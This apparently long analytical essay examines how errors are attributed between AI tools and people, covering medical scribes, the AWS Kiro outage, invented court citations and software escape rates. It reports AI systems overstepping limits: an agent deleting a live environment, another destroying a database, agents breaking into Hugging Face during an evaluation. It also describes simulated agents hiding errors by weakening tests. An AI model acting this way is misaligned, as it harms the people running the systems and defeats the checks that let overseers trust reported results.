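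Better software may also make the remaining AI errors harder to distinguish from human ones. Epic's scribe can look up the patient's records and match a spoken "diuretic" to a prescription for 20 mg of furosemide. This should prevent many errors, but when the software makes the wrong match, the note will contain a real drug at a realistic dose, as it would if the doctor had mixed up two prescriptions.

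An omission leaves no text to examine for clues to its origin. One AI draft at UC Davis left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. If the doctor had signed it unchanged, the note would have looked the same as if the patient had never mentioned them, the microphone had missed them or the doctor had deleted them.

Omissions are also the most common errors. They were the largest category at UC Davis and in the intensive care simulation. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* found 127 errors in 44 drafts from two products, and 88 of them (69%) were omissions.

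O'Kane and colleagues cite rates that allow a rough comparison of harm. Models hallucinated in 1.47% of the sentences in their notes and omitted something relevant from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Reviewers judged that 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. For a consultation with 200 transcript sentences and a 30-sentence note, this gives:

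- hallucinations: 30 × 1.47% = 0.4, of which 0.2 are serious
- omissions: 200 × 3.45% = 6.9, of which 1.2 are serious

A single hallucination is more dangerous than a single omission, but a note of this length would contain about six times as many serious omissions as serious hallucinations. Omissions therefore account for most of the potential harm, and they are the hardest errors to trace from the note alone. They are probably also the hardest for the clinician to catch, because she has to remember the visit to notice that something is missing.

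### Notes that clinicians write unaided

An error rate for AI drafts means little without a rate for the notes the same clinicians would write on their own. Those notes are far from complete. O'Kane and colleagues cite a nursing study in which 50.5% of the patient problems discussed aloud, and 20.8% of the interventions, were missing from the record.

Suppose clinicians working alone omit something important from 25% of their notes, and 18% of notes drafted by an AI scribe have such omissions. The scribe reduces omissions, but an auditor who checked only its drafts would find an 18% error rate and attribute all of it to the AI.

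Few studies measure the error rate of notes written without AI. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, each with one note by the clinician and one by the AI scribe for the same appointment. The scribe's notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 compared with 3.94 out of 5) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 compared with 4.83). Eighteen pairs are too few to establish the difference in accuracy, but its direction fits the wider evidence. O'Kane and colleagues conclude that, in direct comparisons, AI omits less than clinicians but adds more irrelevant or invented material.

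Larger comparisons often use a baseline other than doctors' notes on their own visits. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, specialists wrote notes for 97 recorded visits, and evaluators scored them alongside drafts by Suki's AI scribe. The specialists are likely to be more careful than a busy doctor. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of 710 emergency visits that compared AI with human scribes. The quality was similar for adults, but the AI's notes were worse for children.

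There is also little data on patient outcomes to compare with. *AI Scribes in Health Care* (Leung, Coristine and Benis, 2025) reports that nobody systematically collects data on how many clinical errors result from using medical scribes.

In a good baseline study, researchers would record every visit and randomly choose the visits in which the clinician uses the scribe. Reviewers who don't know which notes involved AI would then compare the signed notes with the recordings. The difference in errors between the two groups would be the effect of using the scribe, including any errors that clinicians introduce or miss when editing its drafts.

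### What the share of edited text measures

Hospitals can measure editing without any reviewers, so it is tempting to use it as a measure of quality. The vendor in the UC Davis pilot counted every word that a physician added, replaced or deleted:

share edited = word-level edits / words in the final note

The median was 9.0%, and physicians left 14.9% of the notes unedited. These figures cover only 960 of the 7,545 notes because of technical problems. Physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

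The formula treats all words alike. In a 300-word note, correcting the prednisone dose from 50 to 15 is one edit, or 0.3%. Moving a correct 30-word paragraph to another section is 30 deletions and 30 additions, or 20%. The result can also exceed 100%, so it isn't strictly a share. A doctor who cuts a 600-word draft down to 200 words makes 400 edits, or 200%.

Heavy editing doesn't necessarily mean the draft was bad. The otolaryngologists (ear, nose and throat specialists) at UC Davis edited more than any other specialty with data, with a median of 34.4%, but they gave a perfect quality score to all 26 drafts they rated.

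Guo and colleagues grouped clinicians' 1,804 edits to 200 notes into 713 passages. The edits most often concerned tests and procedures (40.0% of the passages), symptoms (30.3%) and medications (27.3%). Some corrected apparent mistakes, such as changing the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, from "one pump" to "500 mg". Others added details that the specialty expects, or softened "due to" to "likely due to". Clinicians also edit for billing and legal reasons, according to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, so not every edit can be counted as an AI error.

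Light editing is just as ambiguous, since it can mean a good draft or a careless check. At UC Davis, 32% of the rated drafts had at least one error that counted against their score. Out of 1,000 drafts, 149 would go unedited. That number is the same whether physicians leave only correct drafts alone, in which case none of the 149 contains an error, or leave drafts alone when they are in a hurry, whatever the draft's quality, in which case about 48 do.

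Time is a useful second measure. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. If a log shows that a doctor opened a long draft and signed it ten seconds later, she can't have read it. But this check requires a log of the whole process. Users of four of the six scribes that Ha and colleagues tested copied the note into the patient's record manually, so the hospital's own log may show only the finished text under the doctor's name.

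Changes in the edit rate over time may be more informative than any single value. If the median fell from 9% to 3% in the month after a software update, the model might have improved. If it fell without an update, physicians might be reading the drafts less. Taylor and colleagues suggest watching both heavily edited and unedited notes.

None of this shows how many errors remain after signing. The audits looked at drafts or at the scribes' own output, and Guo and colleagues, who had the final notes, didn't check whether they were correct. *From authoring to editing* points out that relying on clinicians to catch errors assumes that they review competently and that they actually do it, and that the published evidence addresses neither assumption. The closest figure, cited by O'Kane and colleagues, is for notes produced by speech recognition, where human review cut clinically significant errors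 from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewing AI drafts is a different task, because those drafts read fluently even when something is missing.

### Who answers for the signed note

It is clearer who is accountable for an error in a signed note than whether the clinician or the AI introduced it. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* states that, based on precedent, the clinician is responsible for what goes into the record. Meijer and de Jong likewise say that clinicians remain fully responsible for whatever they sign. They write that specialists habitually approve junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, but that this is unsafe for AI drafts, where every line needs reading.

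Ha and colleagues write that AI scribes are unregulated, and that privacy and security laws like Ontario's leave clinicians and institutions to assess the risks and make sure the software works as expected. O'Kane and colleagues report that National Health Service guidance in England makes a risk assessment a precondition for safe use. Vendors may take on some liability through their contracts, but *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* notes that these terms are confidential and differ between organizations.

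An institution's choice of product can also contribute to errors. CP24 reports that Ontario gave relatively little weight to the accuracy of vendors' notes when it assessed them. A clinician who signs a faulty draft from an approved scribe is responsible for the note, but she may have had no say in which scribe she used.

The doctor also has a stake in how long the recording is kept. If the patient on prednisone said "fifty", the recording is her best evidence that she wrote down what she heard, but if the patient said "fifteen", it shows that she signed a note that contradicted the conversation. Once the recording is deleted, after a week in Amsterdam or 30 days in Hawaii, nobody can find out which number the patient said.

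## Incident reports that dispute whether the AI or a person was at fault

After a serious failure, the company usually holds the logs, and the public gets only a statement. If an AI system was involved, the company may blame a person while employees or reporters blame the AI. One such dispute concerns a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

### Two accounts of the Kiro outage

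In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings the system ran on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI. It said a role, the set of permissions that determines what an account may do, had been misconfigured.

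The table compares the two accounts, using Amazon's statements and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | A system that customers use | AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one region in mainland China |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Part played by AI | Kiro chose to delete the environment | AI tools were involved, but by "coincidence" |
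| Access | Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer, who needed no second approval | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Cause | Kiro's decision | The misconfigured role |

In both accounts, an engineer used an AI tool with more access than was safe. Amazon neither confirms nor denies in its blog post that Kiro deleted the environment.

The Financial Times also reported an earlier incident with another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was denying that it affected AWS but not that it happened.

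AWS hasn't published its internal review of the December outage, which could show what the engineer asked Kiro to do, whether Kiro had any indication that the environment was live, and whether it requested authorization before deleting anything. Amazon says that Kiro requests authorization by default. If so, either the engineer approved the deletion or someone had turned the requests off. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that Kiro didn't request authorization, but confirming that would require the review.

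### Changing one element at a time

We can test each account by changing one element and keeping the rest. A person with the same role who made the change by hand could have deleted the environment, as Amazon says, but would not necessarily have done so. If Kiro had worked with a narrower role that didn't allow deletion, AWS's systems would have blocked the command, and Cost Explorer would probably have stayed up.

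These invented figures show the chance that the task ends with the live environment deleted:

| Who makes the change | Broad role | Narrow role |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro | 10% | 0% |
| A person, by hand | 1% | 0% |

With these figures, replacing Kiro with a person would prevent nine in ten such outages, and narrowing the role would prevent all of them. The Financial Times's sources and Amazon would both have identified a real cause, because they compare the outage with different alternatives, and theories of causation don't specify which alternative to use. The two effects add up to more than 100%, so nobody can split the outage into an AI share and a human share.

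The disagreement is about how often people with the broad role would delete live environments. If they did so as often as Kiro, the AI's involvement would be a coincidence, as Amazon says. If they almost never did, Amazon would be right about the role but wrong to add "not AI". Amazon's statement that the same thing "could" happen with any tool or manual action shows only that the rate is above zero.

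Amazon also said that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Comparing mistakes made with and without AI tools is the right kind of evidence, but it requires an error rate for each. AWS could estimate these rates from its own incident records, or by replaying the task with Kiro and separately with engineers.

### Contributing factors

Companies usually investigate failures with a root cause analysis. Investigators build a timeline from logs and interviews, ask what made each event possible, and look for changes that would have prevented the failure or limited the damage. Amazon calls its version Correction of Error and says its teams use it even when customers notice nothing.

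A common technique, the "five whys", starts from the failure and asks why each answer was true. For the Kiro outage, it might go like this:

1. Why did Cost Explorer stop working? Kiro deleted its environment.
2. Why did Kiro do that? It judged that recreating the environment was the best way to make the change.
3. Why could it? It had the engineer's permissions.
4. Why were those so broad? Someone had misconfigured the role.
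5. Why did nobody catch the problem? The engineer didn't need a second person's approval.

The Financial Times's sources emphasize the second answer and Amazon emphasizes the fourth, though both are on the same chain. Investigators choose where to stop on a chain, and the chain leaves out other questions, such as why recovery took so long. Many investigators therefore list contributing factors and look for a remedy for each.

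| Contributing factor | Possible remedy | Remedy that Amazon has named |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro chose a destructive action | Block such actions, or change Kiro's instructions | None |
| The engineer let Kiro work alone | Training, or compulsory authorization requests | Staff training |
| The role was too broad | Narrower roles | None |
| Nobody else had to approve the change | A second approval | Mandatory peer review for production access |
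| Recovery took 13 hours | A tested way to restore the environment | None |

Amazon says it introduced "numerous" safeguards, so it may have done more than the table shows. Peer review is consistent with either account, because a second person can stop an agent's mistake or an engineer's. The training is harder to reconcile with the AI's involvement being a coincidence, because it covers the use of Amazon's AI tools, as Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*. Still, a company may train its staff as a precaution, so the remedies Amazon chose are weak evidence of the cause.

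A year later, AWS previewed separate identities for agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. Whether or not the outage prompted this, a separate identity could let a company give an agent a narrower role than the engineer who runs it and log the agent's actions under its own name.

Incident databases tend to omit this detail. The OECD's incident monitor classes the outage as an "AI Incident" caused by a malfunction. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, the monitor's entry, says that Kiro made "unauthorized changes" and links it to both outages. But the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed the changes and that the other incident involved Q Developer. Kiro may also have worked as designed. The entry's text is labeled "AI generated", and the OECD warns against presenting it as an official view. Anyone who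 counts AI incidents from such a database should check the original reports first.

### When the investigator sells the tool

Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, and GeekWire notes that this makes any story about AI-caused outages particularly unwelcome. If the fault lies in one engineer's permissions, customers have little reason to avoid Kiro. Amazon has also reportedly set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Some AWS employees were skeptical of that push, so the Financial Times's anonymous sources may have had a motive to blame the AI.

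A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. According to the Financial Times, which saw two versions, someone removed the reference before the meeting. Outsiders don't know why, so they can't tell whether the deletion corrected an error in an early draft or concealed AI's role.

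Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless describes the cause as "unrelated to AI" and blames its systems for letting the engineer's error spread.

Amazon's own facts don't support its conclusion that the incident was "unrelated to AI". Its claim that no AI-written code was involved is much narrower. If the tool had detected that the wiki page was out of date, or had given no advice, the engineer would probably not have made the mistake. The tool therefore contributed, along with the engineer, the people who left the wiki out of date and the systems that let the error spread.

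Someone with an incentive to blame the user can still be right. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, lost a website's live database while using Claude Code. A setup mistake on his new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev had no such tool to defend, yet he wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish. His explanation, too, covers one contributing factor, the one he could change.

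Outside investigators can reduce the problem if they have access to the logs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, used the agents' messages to study why the agents had attacked (METR, August 2026). Nobody outside Amazon can do the same for Kiro.

### Terms that make the user responsible

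Contracts for AI tools assign some of the responsibility for errors before anything goes wrong. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The providers consistently gave users rights in the output and made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. OpenAI's terms, for example, require users to evaluate the output for accuracy. Anthropic's terms cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) found that general AI services also make users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs meet the terms.

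Such terms can make "user error" a foregone conclusion, because the user has a duty to check the output and any mistake that gets through counts as a failure of that duty. This is true whatever the agent did, so the finding doesn't show what caused the mistake.

It is also hard to show that a user did check. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compared providers' terms with the documentation for four coding agents and for the platform controls on their work. It found no documented record showing that the user had made the check the terms require. An approval on a pull request shows that someone with the authority to approve it did so, but not what they understood.

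Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but its documentation describes a product that does this evaluation and records the result as an approval. If the AI reviewer in the refund bug had been such a product, its approval would have looked like a completed check, but the shop would still have been responsible for the function.

Farrag and Saber connect this to the "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for when the person nearest a failure is held responsible for it despite having had little control over it. Their preprint hasn't been peer reviewed. Other readers tested eight of its claims that something was missing from the documentation and refuted five, so its remaining claims of this kind deserve some caution.

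### Invented court citations

Lawyers who use AI have a similar duty to check, and courts can question them about what they did. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, a prisoner's lawyers noticed false citations in two motions from the other side and suspected generative AI.

The form of the five citations supported that suspicion. Each had a plausible case name, number, court and date, but the parts didn't belong together. One number led to an unrelated maritime injury case. The only case the court could find under the name in another citation was a traffic case from 1939. A person who miscopies a citation usually has a real case in mind, whereas a language model can produce a citation to a case that doesn't exist.

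The lawyers' declarations to the court then confirmed this. Matthew Reeves, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow, stated that he had asked ChatGPT for cases to support two arguments and had added them without checking that they existed. His colleague William Cranford, who had drafted both motions, put in Reeves's revisions, checked them only for grammar and typos, then signed and filed the motions. Reeves's changes were marked in one motion but not in the other, so without the declarations, only one draft would have shown which citations he had added.

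ChatGPT generated the fake cases, Reeves put them into the motions, and Cranford missed them in his check. The court reprimanded both men and a third lawyer, William Lunsford. It also removed all three from the case and referred them to the state bar. It held that invented citations call for a serious sanction "whether generated by artificial or human intelligence".

Butler Snow had a stake in the outcome, but it told the court that it was reviewing filings by the lawyers involved, going back to April 2023. When the court decided not to suspend the three lawyers, it gave weight to an independent investigation that the firm had commissioned. The court didn't sanction the firm. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that the judge thought the firm had taken reasonable steps to prevent the misconduct. Outsiders can check the results of such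 a review more easily than Amazon's, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation.

The form of an error doesn't always show whether AI or a person was at fault. In an English case, a barrister's written claim for a homeless client contained five fictitious cases, and the first judge couldn't find that AI was to blame, according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025). In a signed witness statement, the barrister denied using generative AI. A higher panel of judges rejected her explanation and concluded that she had either included the fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it, 11KBW (2025) reports.

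In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court referred a barrister to her regulator without needing to decide whether she or an AI tool had invented the cases she cited. The court compared a lawyer who relies on AI research to one who relies on a trainee's work, and said both have the same duty to check it.

Reeves's admission was more useful than the English barrister's denial because it matched the form of the errors and damaged his own reputation. But careless use of AI is less serious than deliberate fabrication, so a lawyer who had invented cases himself would have a reason to blame ChatGPT. A saved chat history would be stronger evidence than either lawyer's word.

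Many cases have neither an admission nor a chat history. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By June 2026 it held 1,600 examples from 35 countries, according to Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*. For some entries, Charlotin lists the AI tool only as "Implied". In one, a debtor without a lawyer cited a single case that the court couldn't find, and the court said the citation might be an AI "hallucination". The debtor could also have mistyped the citation, so a researcher using the database to count AI errors should separate the admitted cases from the inferred ones.

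## Escape rates when authorship is mixed and checks are automated

A manager deciding how much work to give agents needs the escape rate, whereas courts and incident reviews deal with one failure at a time.

escape rate = E / (C + E)

E is the number of escaped errors and C the number of caught ones. Calculating separate escape rates for the AI and for people requires knowing who made each error. Counting C also requires a record of errors fixed long ago, perhaps within seconds of being made.

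### One month, three sets of records

Suppose the online shop's agents and developers make these errors in a month:

| | AI sessions | People |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before any commit | 120 | 10 |
| Caught later by tests or reviewers | 50 | 18 |
| Escaped | 30 | 12 |
| Total | 200 | 40 |

The escape rates depend on which of these errors the shop has on record.

| Records | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
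| Commits, reviews and bug reports | 30 / 80 = 37.5% | 12 / 30 = 40% |
| The same, plus session logs for the AI only | 30 / 200 = 15% | 12 / 30 = 40% |
| Everything, including people's early fixes | 30 / 200 = 15% | 12 / 40 = 30% |

The work is the same in every row. A company is most likely to be in the situation shown in the middle row, because agents write transcripts automatically and people don't. In that row, people's escape rate appears to be 2.7 times the AI's, when the true ratio is 2.

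Even the bottom row doesn't show that the AI is the better programmer. If a new model made 40 errors in its sessions instead of 120, with no other change, total errors would fall from 200 to 120 and the escape rate would rise from 15% to 30 / 120 = 25%. The rate measures how well the checks work on the errors they get, so an author who makes many careless slips and fixes them at once gets a low escape rate. To compare authors, the shop should divide escaped errors by tasks. If agents did 150 tasks that month and people did 50, agents had 0.20 escaped errors per task and people had 0.24, which is much closer than 15% and 30%. Google's C++ data also show that a comparison can differ before and after a check, since AI-generated code had more build failures but fewer reverts.

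Measuring escape rates also requires deciding what counts as an error before a commit. A developer who types the wrong sign and corrects it a second later has hardly made an error. A workable rule is to count only what a check reported, such as a failed test, for both human and AI work.

### Ten errors with two authors

The figures so far assume that every escaped error has one clear author. Suppose instead that 25 of the 42 escaped errors are clearly the AI's, 7 are clearly people's, and 10 are in code that an agent drafted and a person edited. The shop's only records are its commits, reviews and bug reports.

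| How many of the 10 count as the AI's | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 / 75 = 33% | 17 / 35 = 49% |
| 5 | 30 / 80 = 37.5% | 12 / 30 = 40% |
| 6 | 31 / 81 = 38.3% | 11 / 29 = 37.9% |
| 10 | 35 / 85 = 41% | 7 / 25 = 28% |

One error is enough to reverse the order. Splitting each mixed error in half gives the same result as the second row, but this is a bookkeeping choice, not a finding about who made them. The range is wider for people because they have fewer errors, so each doubtful one changes their rate more.

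Better records of the caught errors would help here, even if nobody could attribute the errors in mixed code. With the early fixes included, the AI's escape rate would be between 13% and 17% and people's between 20% and 38%, so the ranges wouldn't overlap. This assumes the caught errors have clear authors, but in practice some of them would be in mixed code too.

### Errors that never reach a commit

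The 120 errors fixed in AI sessions are invented, but Leith measured something similar in a 21,000-line program that recovers the format of the messages Apple's software sends and stores. Claude wrote all of the program's code and tests, in 210 commits and 25 sessions.

Leith used a script to search the session transcripts for cases where a test run fails, Claude edits something, and a later run of overlapping tests passes. The same pattern appears when Claude breaks the code on purpose to see whether a test will fail, then undoes the damage. So a Claude model read and classified each episode, and a person checked every episode the model had classed as an error and found two misclassified.

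Of 105 occasions on which Claude wrote code, 15 (14.3%) included a real error that the tests caught before any commit:

- In 8, the new test was wrong.
- In 4, the program itself was wrong.
- In 3, the program was right but Claude hadn't updated an older test to match.

None of the 15 would appear in a study of the project's history. But the 14.3% is a rate of errors per piece of work, not an escape rate. It covers part of C, and Leith doesn't count the errors that surfaced once the tool was in use.

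If the shop's 120 session fixes have the same breakdown, only 32 of them are fixes to the program, and the AI's escape rate is 30 / (32 + 50 + 30) = 27%. That is close to the 30% rate for people, if their ten early fixes were all to the program. Excluding broken tests from the error count can therefore remove nearly all of the difference between the AI and people.

The study covers one project, directed by one user. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, so some were gone before Leith noticed. With 105 occasions, chance alone could put the true share anywhere from about 9% to 22%. The method detects only errors that made a test fail, so it misses mistakes that Claude spotted by rereading its code or that no test covered. The person checked only the episodes labeled as errors, so the study may have missed real errors that the model labeled as deliberate breakage.

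Leith also knows of no comparable figure for the errors that human developers fix while writing and testing their own code. A fair measurement would have to record people's test runs in the same way as an agent's, and many people test their code less often than an agent does.

*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) uses mutation testing, in which researchers plant small errors in working code and count how many the tests catch. It concludes that Claude's tests are no weaker than people's. That is reassuring about slips such as a wrong sign, but mutation testing changes existing code, and the refund bug was a missing rule, so there was no line to change. In one of the projects studied, a maintainer said that Claude received a ticket number and did the rest largely by itself, including the tests, so anything missing from the ticket would probably be missing from the tests too.

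### What automated steps do to the counts

Many of the checks that produce C now run without people, and they can distort the escape rate in both directions.

**Agents that repair failed builds.** An agent can make a failing test pass by correcting the code or by weakening the test. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) simulates the second possibility. In the simulation, agents do three quarters of the repairs, and 15% of the agents' repairs hide an error. But agents also write extra tests that catch some of the errors the old tests would miss.

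From these settings, one can calculate what happens to 100 errors that reach the automated tests:

| | Strong tests, no agents | Strong tests, agents | Weak tests, no agents | Weak tests, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the tests | 15 | 10.5 | 45 | 31.5 |
| Found, then hidden by an agent | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Still there afterwards | 15 | about 21 | 45 | about 39 |

Agents help the team with weak tests but harm the team with strong tests, whose escaped errors rose from 0.026 to 0.036 per change in the full simulation. Strong tests find more errors, which gives an agent more chances to hide one.

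The strong team would also count the ten hidden errors as caught rather than escaped, because a build log shows a failure followed by a pass whether an error was hidden or properly repaired. Until customers started to find the hidden errors, the team would report an escape rate of about 10% when the real rate was 21%.

The 15% is an assumption that nobody has measured, and the result depends heavily on it. In simulations of the strong team, agents lowered the release failure rate in every setting where they hid fewer than 5% of errors, but in only 2.5% of the settings where they hid 20% or more. A company could find out which case applies by recording whether a person or an agent repaired each failed build and comparing how often errors later surface in the two groups.

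**Agents that repair work already in use.** In the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, agents opened most of the follow-up fixes to their own pull requests. Suppose an agent monitoring the shop had noticed the refund bug in week 2 and corrected it. The error would still count as an escape because it had passed its last check, but no customer would have complained and perhaps nobody would have filed a report. If agents repaired ten such errors without a report in the invented month, the AI's true escape rate would be 40 / 210 = 19%, not the measured 15%.

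**AI reviewers.** *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a workflow in which an AI system comments on a change and its author then reviews it using those comments. Changes that pass the automated quality checks can then be merged without a colleague reading them first. The company counts the defects it later attributes to these changes, which gives it E. An escape rate would also need the problems that authors fixed after reading the AI's comments, and those fixes are not recorded. Without them, C is too small and the escape rate looks higher than it is. Engineers also chose whether to join the early rollout, so a comparison with ordinary review would partly reflect who joined and which changes they submitted this way.

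**Steps that add errors.** Formatters, data imports and nightly jobs can also introduce errors. Suppose a job copies the shop's refunds into its accounts each night and drops the minus signs. It runs after the last check, so every error it makes escapes. If 5 of the 30 escaped errors attributed to the AI came from such jobs, counting them separately lowers the AI's escape rate in the commit records from 30 / 80 = 37.5% to 25 / 75 = 33%. The jobs' escape rate is 100%, which is a good reason to add a check after them.

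*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a log that would capture some of this. For each piece of AI-generated work, a company would record whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, and whether any defect was found during review, between review and production, or in production. The company would also report how long defects took to find, by severity. The paper acknowledges that much of the work will be part human and part AI. Its examples of when a defect is found start at review, so the log would still omit the 120 session fixes and who made each repair.

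Agents are not reliable enough to fill in such a log themselves unchecked. Leith also had two models verify what Claude told its user during the project, and they judged about 90% of its diagnoses to be right. In one wrong case, Claude said a missing file was in a part of the system the user couldn't reach, when in fact every attempt to create the file had failed.

### Errors nobody has found yet

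E grows as people find more errors, so every escape rate is provisional, some much more so than others. In the invented month, the AI's escape rate in the commit records is 37.5% and people's is 40%, and four undiscovered AI errors would reverse the order. With full records, the AI would need 43 undiscovered errors to reach people's 30%.

Newer code has also had less time to fail. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed every change for the same number of days, which makes the comparison fairer but misses errors that appear later in either group.

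One way to estimate how many errors remain is to have two reviewers check the same changes separately. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found, so she probably found about half of all errors, which would make the total about 30. Together they found 25, which leaves about 5.

This works only if the reviewers miss different things. If both are AI models that tend to miss the same errors, such as those involving refunds, 14 of the errors might appear on both lists. The same calculation then gives a total of about 21, all of them found, even if there are really 30.

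Undiscovered errors may not resemble the caught ones. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (2026) compared bugs found before and after release. The post-release bugs had less consistent characteristics and, in C and C++ projects, took longer to fix and needed more complex changes. The study cites an analyst forecast that by 2027 a quarter of escaped software defects will result from too little human oversight of AI-generated code. Checking that forecast would require knowing where each escaped defect originated and why it escaped.

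### Comparing whole workflows

A company that wants to know whether an AI tool lets more errors through can avoid most of these problems by giving the tool to randomly chosen teams and comparing their total escaped errors per task with those of the other teams. This doesn't require knowing who made each error. Errors in mixed code count in full for the team that produced them. Errors caught early aren't counted, so it doesn't matter that nobody logged them.

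If the company can't withhold the tool, it can introduce it to teams at different times. Suppose escaped errors rise from 10 to 15 per 100 tasks in the teams that get the tool, and from 10 to 12 over the same period in the teams still waiting. The estimated effect is 5 − 2 = 3 errors per 100 tasks. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the tool, both groups' error rates would have changed by the same amount.

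To compare estimates with a known true effect, Alenezi also simulated 5,000 teams that adopted AI at different times or never. A simple before-and-after comparison overstated the rise in failed releases by 9%, because failures were becoming more common anyway. A standard regression understated it by 8%. Such regressions partly compare teams that have just adopted AI with teams that already use it, a weakness that *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) also warns about.

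Errors are rare, so studying them takes large samples. In the simulation, 12 teams were enough to detect that AI changed how often teams released software. It took about 48 teams to detect a rise of about four percentage points in the share of releases that failed, and several hundred to find out whether weak teams suffered more than strong ones. Those figures assume perfect records, which real companies don't have.

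In the simulation, AI agents lowered the weak team's share of failed releases from 23.5% to 16.7%, but the number of failed releases per week barely fell, from 0.85 to 0.81. The share fell mainly because the team released more often, in smaller batches.

### Trials that counted errors

Most software studies with this kind of design measure something else. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* looks at how Cursor affected development speed and code complexity in open-source projects. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomized trial, tested whether code written with AI help is harder for other people to change later, and found no reliable difference. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomized safety trial at Meta that tested whether AI-suggested fixes for reviewers' comments slowed reviews down. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compares developers'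 output before and after they began using AI at a company that required it. It dates each developer's start from usage logs, because the "created by AI" label on pull requests may miss or misattribute AI help. This is easier than labeling each change correctly, since the study needs only one date per developer.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and marked suspicious areas for them. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a screening that didn't detect them and before the next one, or within two years. They are close to escaped errors, although some will have been too small to see at the screening.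 *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the number of cancers caught at screening.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Caught at screening (C) | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers (E) | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| E / (C + E) | 19.5% | 26.0% |

Nobody had to decide whether the AI or a radiologist had missed a particular cancer.

The escape rate fell mainly because C, the number of cancers caught, rose. The rise in C alone would have lowered the rate to 21.6%, compared with 23.7% for the drop in interval cancers alone. That drop could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. So even with more than 100,000 women, the trial shows that AI-supported screening caught a larger share of cancers and was no worse on missed ones by the trial's standard, but not that it reduced missed cancers. The distinction matters if some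 of the extra cancers caught would never have made anyone ill, though the European panel thinks most of the extra detections were of real benefit. Similarly, an AI code reviewer could lower a software team's escape rate by flagging hundreds of trivial problems, without protecting any customers.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit. A random half of the clinicians at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi received the tool. Independent physicians who didn't know about it then rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error every 18 visits.

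These errors remained in the finished record after the tool's check, so they give E for the whole workflow. For clinicians who didn't have the tool, the study also logged the alerts it would have shown. Companies could copy this "shadow mode" for AI code reviewers by running the reviewer on every change but showing its comments on only half, so they would know what it flagged in both groups.

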